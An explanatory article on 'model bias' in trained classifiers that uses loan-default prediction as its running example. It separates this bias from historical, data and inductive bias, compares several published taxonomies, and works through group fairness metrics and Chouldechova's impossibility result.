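# Model bias: telling bias in a trained classifier apart from bias in its data and in the learning process

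## Where can bias enter when a classifier is trained?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as e-mails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into likely to repay or likely to default. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from past cases with known outcomes, and people usually call the result a model. Banks, employers and courts now use such models, and critics often describe them as biased. The word causes confusion because people in the field use it for unequal conditions in society, for faults in data, for the assumptions a learning method needs in order to work, and for skewed behaviour in the trained model. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) proposed the name "model bias" for the last of these.

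Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. For each past borrower, it has a row of data containing features, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and a label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The lender trains a model on some of these rows, the training set, and keeps others back as a test set to check the model on cases it wasn't trained on. Some characteristics of a borrower are protected attributes, meaning that unequal treatment based on them is legally or morally suspect. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) lists race, religion, sex, marital status and age among the protected attributes in US lending law.

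### From the world to a data set

Even if a lender's records are complete and accurate, they may contain a pattern that people object to, because the pattern exists in the world. Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this historical bias in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. Income is the clearest example in lending. Gillis points to the racial and gender pay gaps in the United States, which may come from unequal access to higher education or from discrimination in the labour market. Accurate income data will contain these gaps, even though the lender did not create them. Debt data can also contain historical bias, because payday lenders often target minorities, who then build up larger debts.

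Whether to call such a pattern "bias" depends on how one thinks the world ought to be, which inspecting the data cannot settle. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) reserves "bias" for systematic error, so it treats a real and correctly measured difference between two populations as a characteristic of those populations, however unfair the difference may be. This disagreement over naming is one reason to distinguish historical bias from data bias, the skew that enters while people specify a task and then sample, measure and label the data for it.

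Bias can first enter when someone decides which features to record and what exactly to predict. Hellström and colleagues call a skew in these choices specification bias. In credit scoring, for example, someone has to define "default". *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, in which a loan is labelled bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. A borrower who falls two months behind and then catches up counts as good. If irregular pay is more common in one group than in another, changing the threshold from three months to two would raise the first group's recorded default rate by more, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. The lender's goal also matters because, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out, a bank may be trying to maximise profit, and the most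 profitable borrower is not necessarily the one least likely to default.

In practice, the target can drift far from the original aim. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project at a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who were looking for car finance. Managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was one that a given dealer could finance, which meant predicting dealers' decisions. Few dealers shared those decisions, so the staff used credit scores instead, although they had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. When market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, "quality" became "credit score above 500". The company halted the project because its models did little better than a coin flip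 on leads near the cut-off, so the case shows how a target variable comes about but not how a working model would have affected applicants.

The choice of features can also introduce bias. If a lender removes race from its data but keeps the applicant's area code, and the two are strongly correlated, the area code will act as a proxy for race.

The lender next needs training examples, but it observes repayment only for people it lent money to. Sampling bias is the over- or under-representation of some part of the population in the data, and a lender's own approval policy routinely produces it. This is usually hard to show because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues could show it because Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Of the 39,579 applicants accepted in the ordinary way,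 39% turned out to be bad risks, compared with 66% in the random sample. A training set of accepted borrowers therefore describes a much safer population than the full pool of applicants, and a test set drawn from the same borrowers will make the model look better than it is.

Adding another forty thousand accepted loans would not narrow the gap, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error. It also matters why the rows are missing. If the lender decides only by a fixed scorecard, the recorded features fully account for who was turned away. Statisticians call such data, somewhat misleadingly, "missing at random". But if staff also refuse people because of a court judgment that never enters the data, accepted and rejected applicants with identical features differ in a way that nobody can recover from the features alone.

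Even a perfectly representative sample may contain too little data about a small group. In discussing "representation bias", Suresh and Guttag give the example of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. A representative sample contains few of its members, so the model is likely to be less robust for them.

Measurement bias arises when the recorded value differs systematically from what it is supposed to record. Many quantities cannot be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which has to be inferred from observable properties under certain assumptions. Gillis observes that even with income, a lender must define it and decide how to calculate it. A lender that counts only salaried pay will understate the income of a person who lives on several small irregular jobs. Records can also contain plain mistakes.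 Gillis cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that 21% of the consumers in its sample had a confirmed error on at least one of three credit reports. This shows that errors are common, but not that they fall more heavily on one group, which would make them a bias against that group.

Historical bias and measurement bias are often hard to tell apart in a real data set, as Gillis concedes, though the distinction is clear in theory. A low recorded income may mean that someone is underpaid or that the lender has under-recorded their pay. Authors also define the categories differently. Suresh and Guttag count the choice of a poor proxy as measurement bias, whereas Hellström and colleagues put it under a separate heading, specification.

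The last step in making the data is labelling. When the label is an event, such as three months of missed payments, this step involves no human judgement beyond defining the event. But a new lender has no repayment history, so it might ask staff to label old applications "approve" or "do not approve". Their prejudices may affect these labels, which is called annotator bias. This bias can also favour a group, if annotators approve its members too generously. When the labels instead come from a bank's past decisions about its customers, Hellström and colleagues class the resulting skew as historical bias. The same loan officer's prejudice is therefore classed differently depending on whether the officer was deciding about a customer or labelling a data set.

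### Learning as a search among functions

With the data in hand, training can begin. Hellström and colleagues write it as a minimisation problem:

$$f^* = \underset{f \in \Omega}{\arg\min}\; L(f), \qquad L(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of features for borrower $i$, $y_i$ is that borrower's label, and $N$ is the number of borrowers in the training set. A function $f$ takes a list of features and returns an estimate of the chance of default. $\Omega$ is the set of functions that the method is allowed to consider. The loss $L$ measures how badly a function fits the data, and $f^*$ is the function in $\Omega$ with the smallest loss. When $f$ returns 0.9, a borrower who defaulted adds $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$ to the loss, and one who repaid adds $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$. Squared error is one of several possible losses.

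Hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the rule for when to stop training, are set outside this search. The developer picks them beforehand, or tries several and compares the results on data set aside for the purpose. These choices influence which function the search produces, so Hellström and colleagues speak of "hyperparameter bias".

The formula needs an $\Omega$ because a learner that admits every possible function, though it might seem more even-handed, cannot generalize from the data. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, explained why in a 1980 paper, "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations". An example with four borrowers illustrates his point.

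| Borrower | Steady job | High debt | Earlier missed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | repaid |
| B | yes | yes | no | repaid |
| C | no | no | yes | defaulted |
| D | no | yes | yes | defaulted |

The rules "anyone with an earlier missed payment will default" and "anyone without a steady job will default" both fit all four people in the table. If a fifth person applies with a steady job, low debt and an earlier missed payment, the first rule predicts default and the second predicts repayment. The data in the table don't support one rule over the other.

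Other functions fit the table too. Three yes-or-no features allow eight profiles, and the table covers four. Each of the other four could have either outcome, so $2^4 = 16$ functions fit the data perfectly. Eight of them predict that the new applicant will default and eight predict repayment, and the same tie holds for every other profile missing from the table. If the lender grants the loan and the borrower repays, eight functions remain, and they split four against four on each of the three remaining profiles. A learner with no preference among functions that fit equally well can therefore reproduce the outcomes in its training data but has no basis for predicting the outcome for any other profile. The problem is worse with realistic data. The Monedo data have 2,409 features and fewer than 60,000 applications. Even if every feature were yes-or-no, the number of possible profiles would have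 726 digits.

Mitchell defined "bias", in the wording that Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training cases. Today it is usually called inductive bias. The term is neutral, and every method that generalises has some inductive bias. Bridge (2026), in the university course *Bias in Machine Learning*, gives standard examples: linear regression chooses only among linear models, lasso regression favours models that use few features, and decision trees produce step functions.

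Such preferences do not always narrow the choice to one function. In the table above, a preference for rules that use a single feature eliminates fourteen of the sixteen functions and leaves the two we began with. Something else has to decide between them, perhaps only the order in which the software tries the features, and that decision determines whether the fifth applicant gets the loan.

If $\Omega$ is too large, the chosen function may fit chance patterns in the training set and do badly on new applicants, which is overfitting. If it is too small, no function in it fits either the old cases or the new ones well, which is underfitting. The effect of the allowed functions' shape is clearest where there are no training data. Kozodoi and colleagues note that tree-based methods cannot extrapolate beyond the feature values seen among accepted borrowers, but that logistic regression, which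 turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, can. If no accepted borrower had debts above 50% of annual income, a tree will treat an applicant with debts of 90% just like an otherwise identical one at 50%, while logistic regression will continue the trend it found at lower levels. Either may be wrong, and the lender cannot check which from the training set because it contains no borrowers with such high debts.

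### From score to decision

The fitted model gives each new applicant a score, here an estimated probability of default, and the lender uses a threshold to turn that score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.2, an applicant who scores 0.15 gets the loan and one who scores 0.25 does not. The threshold comes from the lender's costs, not from training. Since a bad loan usually costs more than a missed good one, the lender has reason to set it low. Two lenders with the same model and different thresholds will refuse different people, so anyone measuring model bias has to state whether they are measuring it in the scores or in the decisions.

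The applicants a model scores may also differ from the borrowers it was trained on, because the lender has moved into a new region or the economy has changed. The model's decisions then affect its later training data. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that scores a batch of applicants, accepts those below the threshold, observes who repays, adds the accepted applicants to the training set and refits the model, repeating this 500 times. The training set grew each round, but only with accepted applicants. For one simulated feature, no accepted borrower had a value in the range where applicants overall were most concentrated.

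## Why give bias in the fitted model its own name?

Suppose a lender finds that its finished model wrongly refuses women more often than men. This finding describes the model's behavior but doesn't identify which step in building the model caused it. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, describe two invented cases in which similar symptoms have different causes. A medical researcher sees that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves for women. A co-worker who is hiring laboratory technicians sees that a model for rating candidates seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the added data has the same kind of labels as the original: ratings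 that people gave, which may differ from how qualified the candidates were.

Both colleagues could truthfully report "bias against women", but no one could tell from that phrase whether collecting more data would help. Hellström et al. noticed in their literature survey that authors often use "bias" for both the skew in a finished model and its suspected causes. They proposed the term "model bias" for the skew "as it appears and is analyzed in the final model".

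### The 2020 taxonomy

In their scheme, three groups of possible causes come before the model: a biased world, data generation and learning. For a lender, pay gaps in the income data belong to the biased world, the missing records of rejected applicants belong to data generation, and the choice of the function space $\Omega$ belongs to learning. The scheme also has entries that a loan example illustrates less well.

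Co-occurrence bias, which they count as part of the biased world, is one of these. In one data set they cite, the label "cooking" appears with "woman" disproportionately often. To measure this, researchers calculate the share of cases with "woman" among those where "cooking" appears with either "woman" or "man". With two groups, a share above one half counts as a sign of bias. This test is crude because if two thirds of the people in the data are women, one would expect a share of two thirds even if cooking and gender were unrelated.

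Inherited bias enters during data generation, when one model's output becomes another model's input. If a smile detector works less well on older faces, a second model that uses its output as a feature can inherit the bias. The taxonomy places uncertainty bias under learning. A bank may require a model to be at least 80% sure before it approves a loan, and models are usually less sure about groups with little data. The bank can then refuse loans to members of a small group even though the model classes them as "approve". Placing this under learning is debatable, since the bank usually sets the 80% threshold by hand and could change it without retraining anything.

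Model bias is distinct from all of these causes. Hellström and colleagues describe it using nine statistical conditions, most of which compare error rates or approval rates between groups, and they mention causal versions of several. A model that fails a condition is biased in that respect, whatever caused the failure.

### Why cause and effect need different words

The argument for a separate name is that bias in the data or the learning process does not always produce bias in the model. If a lender's past borrowers happen to include too many people born in January, and birth month has nothing to do with repayment, the data are skewed but the model's decisions need not be. In other cases, skewed data do bias the model. Hellström and colleagues give the example of a set of pictures in which most snowmobiles stand in snow. A classifier trained on them may rely on the snow and miss snowmobiles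 indoors.

Some of the causes of model bias are also useful. A learner with no inductive bias cannot generalise, and nobody can set up a learning task without choosing features and a target. Strengthening inductive bias can even reduce model bias. For example, if the lender wants a model with the same error rate for men and women, it can remove from $\Omega$ every function that fails this condition and then minimise the same loss over the remaining functions.

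For example, a training set might contain equal numbers of men and women, and two candidate functions might return only 0 or 1, so that the loss counts mistakes. One function errs on 8% of the men and 16% of the women, or 12% overall. The other errs on 13% of each. Ordinary training picks the first function, but training that requires equal error rates picks the second. This adds one mistake per hundred applicants overall, with the error rate rising by five points for men and falling by three for women. Equal error rates on the training set also do not guarantee equal rates among new applicants. Hellström and colleagues add that the restricted problem is much harder to solve, so researchers have approximated the condition instead.

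With one word for both things, the lender would have to report that it had reduced the bias by increasing the bias.

### The trouble with "algorithmic bias"

Hellström and colleagues considered the well-known term "algorithmic bias" but rejected it because, in their view, people usually use it to mean the "societal effects of biased systems", and they wanted something broader. A broader term can cover the snowmobile classifier, even though indoor snowmobiles are not a protected group. Hellström and colleagues do remark that the owner of a snowmobile shop might feel discriminated against if a search engine could not find the shop's products. But most of their nine conditions compare people who differ in a protected attribute, so much of the breadth goes unused in practice.

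Their account of how people use "algorithmic bias" is only partly right. It fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's early and influential "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) reasonably well. Stinson (2022) explains in *Fuck the Algorithm* that Friedman and Nissenbaum equated morally significant bias with unfair discrimination and judged it by outcomes. They counted a system as biased if it denied some people an opportunity or a good on unreasonable grounds, whatever its designers intended. They sorted such bias by origin. Preexisting bias was already present in society or in the designers. Technical bias comes from limitations such as a screen too small to show every option. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for instance when people who cannot read have to follow its written instructions.

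Stinson finds this division too coarse for present purposes, and uses the app Street Bump to show why. The app detected bumps in the road from inside a moving car and reported them so that the city could plan repairs, but smartphones were much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods. One could call the resulting skew preexisting, because wealth was already unequal, technical, because the app needed certain phones, or emergent, because the designers misjudged who would be able to use it.

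Hellström and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) for the term, but their description does not match that paper well. Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, and stress that the same thing can deviate from one standard but not from another. In the US figures they quote, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and on how the actual distribution came about.

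Danks and London list five sources of algorithmic bias:

- the training data
- the use of information that the algorithm ought to ignore, or the neglect of information that would have helped it
- the processing itself, for example through a statistically biased estimator
- the transfer of a system to a setting outside its intended use
- a user's misreading of the output

Whether a model is biased depends on the standard used to judge it. A self-driving car that has learned only from traffic in Pittsburgh is biased if its makers meant it for the whole United States, but perhaps not if they meant it for Pittsburgh. Sometimes a developer has to choose which standard to violate. Leaving out a legally protected variable that carries real statistical information satisfies the law but violates the statistical standard. A developer might even train a health-care model on data that deliberately misrepresent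 the present population, so that the model does not perpetuate an injustice. Societal effects are only some of the issues that people call "algorithmic bias", and Danks and London complain that the term covers so many that it has "little coherent content".

Suresh and Guttag also find the term vague, and they break it down by source of harm. Their 2019 version lists six sources: historical bias, representation bias, measurement bias, aggregation bias (using one model for groups that need different ones), evaluation bias (using a benchmark that does not resemble the people the model will serve) and deployment bias (using the model for something other than its intended purpose). The 2021 version adds learning bias, which arises when modelling choices enlarge differences in performance between kinds of example. Hellström and colleagues use "learning bias" as another name for inductive bias,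 so that phrase also has two meanings.

In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane defines algorithmic bias as prejudicial, inaccurate or otherwise disparate "performance or outcomes", which covers both the model and what happens to people. Birhane writes that model-level problems are the form researchers study most, but that people also use the term as shorthand for trouble at any stage, from framing the problem to deployment.

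"Societal effects" is therefore too narrow a summary of what "algorithmic bias" covers. A better reason to avoid the term is that it covers causes, models and effects together, while Hellström and colleagues needed a name for the model's behaviour alone. Theirs is the only one of these accounts with a separate category for the finished model.

| Account | What it sorts | Own category for the finished model? |
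|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Three origins of unfairness in computer systems | No |
| Danks and London | Five sources of algorithmic bias | No; "algorithmic bias" is the result of any of the five |
| Suresh and Guttag | Seven sources of harm | No; the learned function appears only in the formal part |
| Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science | Bias from data, and bias from training and evaluation | No |
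| Hellström and colleagues | Three groups of causes, and the model | Yes, "model bias" |

Suresh and Guttag come close to supplying the missing category in the formal part of their paper. They write $f_{\text{ideal}}$ for the function one would learn from the true quantities in the whole target population, and $f_{\text{actual}}$ for the function that training produces from proxies measured in a sample. For a lender, $f_{\text{ideal}}$ would relate applicants' actual finances to their actual creditworthiness, while $f_{\text{actual}}$ relates recorded income to a default flag among accepted borrowers. A third function, $h$, stands for whatever turns the model's output into a decision, such as a loan officer's judgement.

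A systematic gap between $f_{\text{actual}}$ and $f_{\text{ideal}}$, which Suresh and Guttag leave unnamed, could reasonably be called model bias, but that definition would miss some cases. If women's incomes are lower because employers discriminate, even $f_{\text{ideal}}$ will reflect that discrimination, and a model that matched it perfectly could still fail a test of equal approval rates. Counting that failure as model bias requires a standard other than the ideal function.

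### What counts as the algorithm

Another drawback of the term "algorithmic bias" is that people disagree about what an algorithm is. Stinson distinguishes three meanings. To some engineers, an algorithm is a piece of mathematics, so calling it biased sounds like a category mistake. Critics usually mean an entire automated decision system in its social setting, such as face recognition used by a police force, and such a system can obviously be biased. Stinson prefers an intermediate meaning common in computer science, a set of rules for carrying out a specific task.

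Alphabetical order shows why the task matters. Conference organisers who use it to divide people between registration desks treat everyone alike. If they used it to hand out something scarce, people with names at the end of the alphabet would lose out, and such names are more common in some racial groups than in others. Stinson calculated from US census data for 2000 that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a last name beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

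In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order but could not hire teachers fast enough. Classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers at first, so children whose names began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson once supervised a university exam for the last alphabetical section of a very large course, where all but one of the roughly 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. Alphabetical order sorted people by race there too, but their exam room was as well lit and well supplied as the others, so nobody was worse off.

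The Toronto case involved no trained model. Stinson uses it to argue against the view that the remedy for a biased system is better data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun defended that view in a 2020 dispute with Timnit Gebru. In Toronto, the children's names were already correct, so better data would not have fixed the problem.

Stinson also separates where a bias sits in a system from who, if anyone, is responsible for it. People can collect a biased data set without behaving badly, and a model can be unsound even if its programmer meant well. Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which reckless people knowingly create an unreasonable risk, while negligent people are unaware of a risk they should have seen. Stinson calls a 2016 attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces negligent, because the researchers could easily have found out what was wrong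 with earlier projects of this kind. The Toronto case might be a borderline case, since it is hard to say whether the boards should have foreseen the delay. "Model bias" refers only to the location of a bias, so using the term for a lender's model does not in itself accuse anyone at the lender of wrongdoing.

Stinson's main example of bias in model building shows that the boundary between algorithm and model is uncertain. When the pandemic cancelled the 2020 A-level exams, which decide university places in much of the UK, officials used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, A*, the model could not predict one for anybody there. The fault lay in how tightly the model tied each pupil's grade to the school's record. Stinson argues that the data were not at fault, because they included every school's past results, and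 that it was reasonable to use the past relationship between teachers' grades and exam results.

Stinson anticipates the quibble that this tie was a design decision and therefore part of the algorithm, and notes that people in machine learning sometimes use "model" and "algorithm" interchangeably. That habit is also a problem for the term "model bias", which is useful only if "model" means the fitted function rather than the procedure that fitted it.

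### Biased processes and biased outcomes

Philosophers have made a similar distinction outside machine learning. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes and argues that either can occur without the other. A review in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of polling a single city to learn about the whole United States. The method is biased, but the result is unbiased if the city happens to match the national population perfectly. For the reverse case, an unbiased process with a biased outcome, the review gives the example of asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of the reviewer's philosophical work and getting one that greatly exaggerates the work's importance.

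In these terms, training is a process and the fitted model is its outcome, but the model is also a process, since it takes in applications and puts out scores or decisions. In any given week, chance could lead a biased model to refuse equal shares of men and women, or an unbiased one to refuse unequal shares. A claim of model bias therefore has to be about how the model behaves across a population of cases, and the results from one batch are only evidence of that behavior.

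Kelly describes bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". This resembles Danks and London's definition, except that the word "systematic" rules out random error. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that even systematic error is not always bias. A basketball referee might always penalise the attacking player when the rules blame the defender, and do so equally often for both teams. This referee departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call the referee incompetent rather than biased.

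The same objection applies to models. If a lender's model overstates every applicant's chance of default by ten percentage points, its errors are systematic but favour no group over another. This counts as model bias under a broad definition, but may not under the definition built into most statistical tests. Anyone who reports model bias should therefore state whether they mean any systematic departure from the standard or only one that differs between groups.

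*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) contrasts Kelly's account with a functional one that Johnson helped to develop. On the functional account, bias is whatever leads a reasoner to one conclusion when the evidence fits several, and it is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, a flat picture of a shaded circle could show a bump, a hollow or a plain disc, but people tend to see a particular one because their visual system works as if light comes from above. Bias in this functional sense is close to inductive bias, whereas bias in Kelly's sense is closer to model bias.

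Johnson nevertheless wants a single concept to cover both. Three imaginary evaluators reject a woman named Mary for graduate study in mathematics. One openly believes that women are worse at abstract thought, one sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary somehow unsuitable, and the third is a program called MatGPT that has learned from past admissions. On the functional account, all three have the same bias because they move from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable". MatGPT's bias could consist of a simple rule that compares applicants with successful past students, most of them men. A program like this may keep all its past cases and consult them for every new decision, which makes it hard to separate the model from the data. A claim of model bias only requires testing how the program treats applicants, and that is still possible.

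Philosophers also dispute whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker argues against positing one in *Comments on Kelly* (2025), and Kelly answers several critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). Machine learning researchers probably don't need to settle the dispute, because "inductive bias" has a technical definition that doesn't depend on what the ordinary word means.

### The other "model bias"

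Some writers already use "model bias" for what is better called estimation bias. This is the gap between the best possible prediction for a case and a learning method's typical prediction for it over many training sets.

Say that 30% of applicants with a certain combination of features default. A lender could in principle draw a large number of training sets of the same size from the same population and fit a model to each. If these models' predictions for such applicants average 20%, the method's estimation bias for them is ten percentage points. The one model that the lender actually has might predict 29% or 12%. (Stinson's "estimator bias" is looser. It is the difference between a value in one sample and the value in the population, such as an average height of 210 cm in the sample against 170 cm in the population.)

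Estimation bias is a property of a learning method and, with variance and noise, one of the standard components of prediction error. Hellström and colleagues define model bias as a property of a single fitted function. Either can occur without the other. If two groups default on loans at different rates, a method with no estimation bias will typically reproduce the difference, and the resulting model will fail a test that requires equal approval rates. Conversely, a method that overstates everyone's risk by the same amount has estimation bias, though its models may treat the groups alike.

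Confusing statistical bias with discrimination can lead to bad advice. Danks and London point out that people often deliberately choose a statistically biased estimator because it varies less from one small sample to the next, which makes the system more reliable. If a report said that a lender's model had "high model bias" in the statistical sense, a reader who took this to mean discrimination might demand a more flexible method. That change could leave the treatment of the groups as it was and make predictions for a small group more erratic.

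### Is the new term worth having?

Before Hellström and colleagues proposed the term "model bias", authors were already causing confusion by calling the skew in a model "bias" with no qualifier. Adding "model" at least makes clear where the bias is. However, the field already has so many uses of "bias" that it may not seem to need another, and the same paper introduced several other new names, including specification bias, inherited bias and hyperparameter bias. "Model bias" also already has a different meaning in statistics.

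That is a stronger reason to have a name than to choose this one. The only alternative they discuss is "algorithmic bias". A phrase such as "disparity in the model's output" would avoid confusion with estimation bias and work well for comparing groups of people, though it would be awkward for the snowmobiles.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology object that the term "algorithmic bias" is too abstract. They argue that it makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical accident and leaves out power, such as who can put whom under surveillance. The objection applies even more strongly to "model bias", which covers only the model. But the narrower term also makes the omission easier to see. A company that reports no model bias on a stated test is plainly making no claim about whether anyone should use the system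 at all, whereas one that announces its system is free of "algorithmic bias" seems to be vouching for everything about it.

A deeper objection is that bias is not an intrinsic property of an AI system and means something only relative to goals or references (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026, *The Gold in Bias*). Hellström and colleagues themselves give the example of a model that predicts whether a bank will accept an application. The model ought to reproduce the bank's prejudices, because otherwise its predictions will be wrong. The same model would be objectionable if it were used to advise the bank on whom to accept.

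The term is still valid, but a claim of model bias is incomplete until someone specifies the standard, the population and the use. After that, whether the model departs from the standard is a question of fact. The departure can be attributed to the model, even though the standard comes from outside it, because changing only the model can change the departure. Suppose a lender tries two models on the same applicants with the same threshold. The first refuses 12% of the women who would have repaid and 6% of the men who would have repaid, while the second refuses 8% and 7%. Only the model changed, so the drop in the gap from six points to one is due to the model.

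Recent overviews have not adopted "model bias" as a category. Maghool and Ceravolo catalogue 30 types of bias and trace them to societal prejudices, human subjectivity and technical limitations. They group the types under social bias, data representation bias, measurement and decision bias, and usage bias, with no heading for the fitted model itself. Their evaluation scheme still depends on the underlying idea, because it compares what a model has learned with what the data contain and with what the real-world system requires. The encyclopedia entry, which cites work from as late as June 2025, still uses "algorithmic bias" but describes it as highly contested. Anyone who writes "model bias" in 2026 therefore still has to define it and explain that it does not mean estimation bias.

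## How is bias in a fitted model measured?

Testers usually run the fitted model on cases with known outcomes and compare the results between groups. Suppose a lender does this for two groups of 2,000 applicants each. The base rate, meaning the share who default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The model flags the applicants it classes as likely defaulters. Each group then has four counts, the flagged and unflagged applicants who defaulted and the flagged and unflagged applicants who didn't.

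| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 700 | 280 |
| Flagged, repaid | 175 | 70 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 300 | 120 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 825 | 1,530 |

Most measures of model bias are ratios of these counts. Below, $Y=1$ means that an applicant defaults, $\hat{Y}=1$ that the model flags the applicant, and $G$ is the applicant's group. A model meets a condition if the measure is the same for both groups, or in practice nearly the same.

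| What should be equal | In symbols | In words | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | $P(\hat{Y}\neq Y \mid G)$ | share of all applicants the model gets wrong | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G)$ | share of repayers it flags | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | $P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G)$ | share of defaulters it misses | 30% | 30% |
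| False discovery rate | $P(Y=0 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G)$ | share of flagged applicants who repay | 20% | 20% |
| False omission rate | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=0, G)$ | share of unflagged applicants who default | 26.7% | 7.3% |
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G)$ | share of all applicants it flags | 43.8% | 17.5% |

Equalized odds requires both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, so this model fails it. The model does have equal false discovery rates, a condition many authors call predictive parity and state in terms of the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged applicants who default. The PPV is 80% in both groups.

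Here, a "positive" is a decision that is unfavourable to the applicant. Hellström and colleagues instead code the favourable decision as 1, so a false positive in their formulas is someone who gets a loan and fails to repay it. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires first checking how each one codes the decision.

Calibration applies to the score $S$ rather than to the yes-or-no decision. It requires that a given score go with the same default rate in both groups:

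$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every } s$$

A stricter version of calibration also requires the default rate among applicants who score $s$ to equal $s$, so that 30% of the applicants who score 0.3 default. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the lender flags everyone above 0.2, and the flagged applicants all score 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, then 80% of those flagged in group A will default but only 40% in group B.

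The four-fifths rule in US employment law is similar to demographic parity but looser. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). If the lender approves everyone it doesn't flag, it approves 56% of group A and 82.5% of group B. The ratio is 0.68, so the model would fail this test.

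Reporting only one measure can make this model look biased either against group A or in its favor. Its false positive rates suggest that it is too strict with group A, because it refuses creditworthy people there four times as often as in group B. But the people it approves in group A also default more often than those it approves in group B, which could suggest that it is too lenient with group A.

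A gap in one test set can also be due to chance. The 13-point gap in false positive rates here is about ten times its standard error. But if only 50 people in group A had repaid, the standard error of that group's rate alone would be more than five points. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests whether each gap is larger than chance would produce.

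### Individual and causal measures

A lender could equalise every rate in the table and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) defines this to mean that if two people are within $\epsilon$ of each other in the qualities that matter for the task, their outcomes must be within $\epsilon'$ of each other. Someone has to decide which qualities matter and how to measure the distance, and the qualities may be unobservable.

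Causal measures are about why a gap exists. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias. The paper applies these definitions to Griggs v. Duke Power Co., a US case about an employer that required a high-school diploma the job didn't call for. Race affected who had a diploma, so under these definitions the company had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity.

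Measuring such effects requires a causal diagram as well as data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which applies causal measures to a criminal risk score, notes that a defendant's prior record could be either a confounder or a mediator. A confounder influences both the score and the apparent effect of race without being caused by race, whereas a mediator carries part of race's effect to the score. The same records can give different answers depending on which role the diagram assigns to the prior record.

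### Why a model cannot meet every condition

The unequal false positive rates in the lending example follow from the other figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states the relation as an identity, which takes only a few steps to derive. If a group has $N$ members and base rate $p$, it contains $pN$ defaulters, and the model catches $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For each defaulter it catches, it also flags $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ repayers. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ repayers gives the rate:

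$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

This is $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$ for group A and $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.7 \approx 0.044$ for group B, with only the first factor differing between them.

The identity implies that if two groups have different base rates, a model with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for both must have unequal false positive rates, unless it never flags a repayer. This is arithmetic on four counts, so it also applies to a loan officer's decisions, and retraining a model cannot change it.

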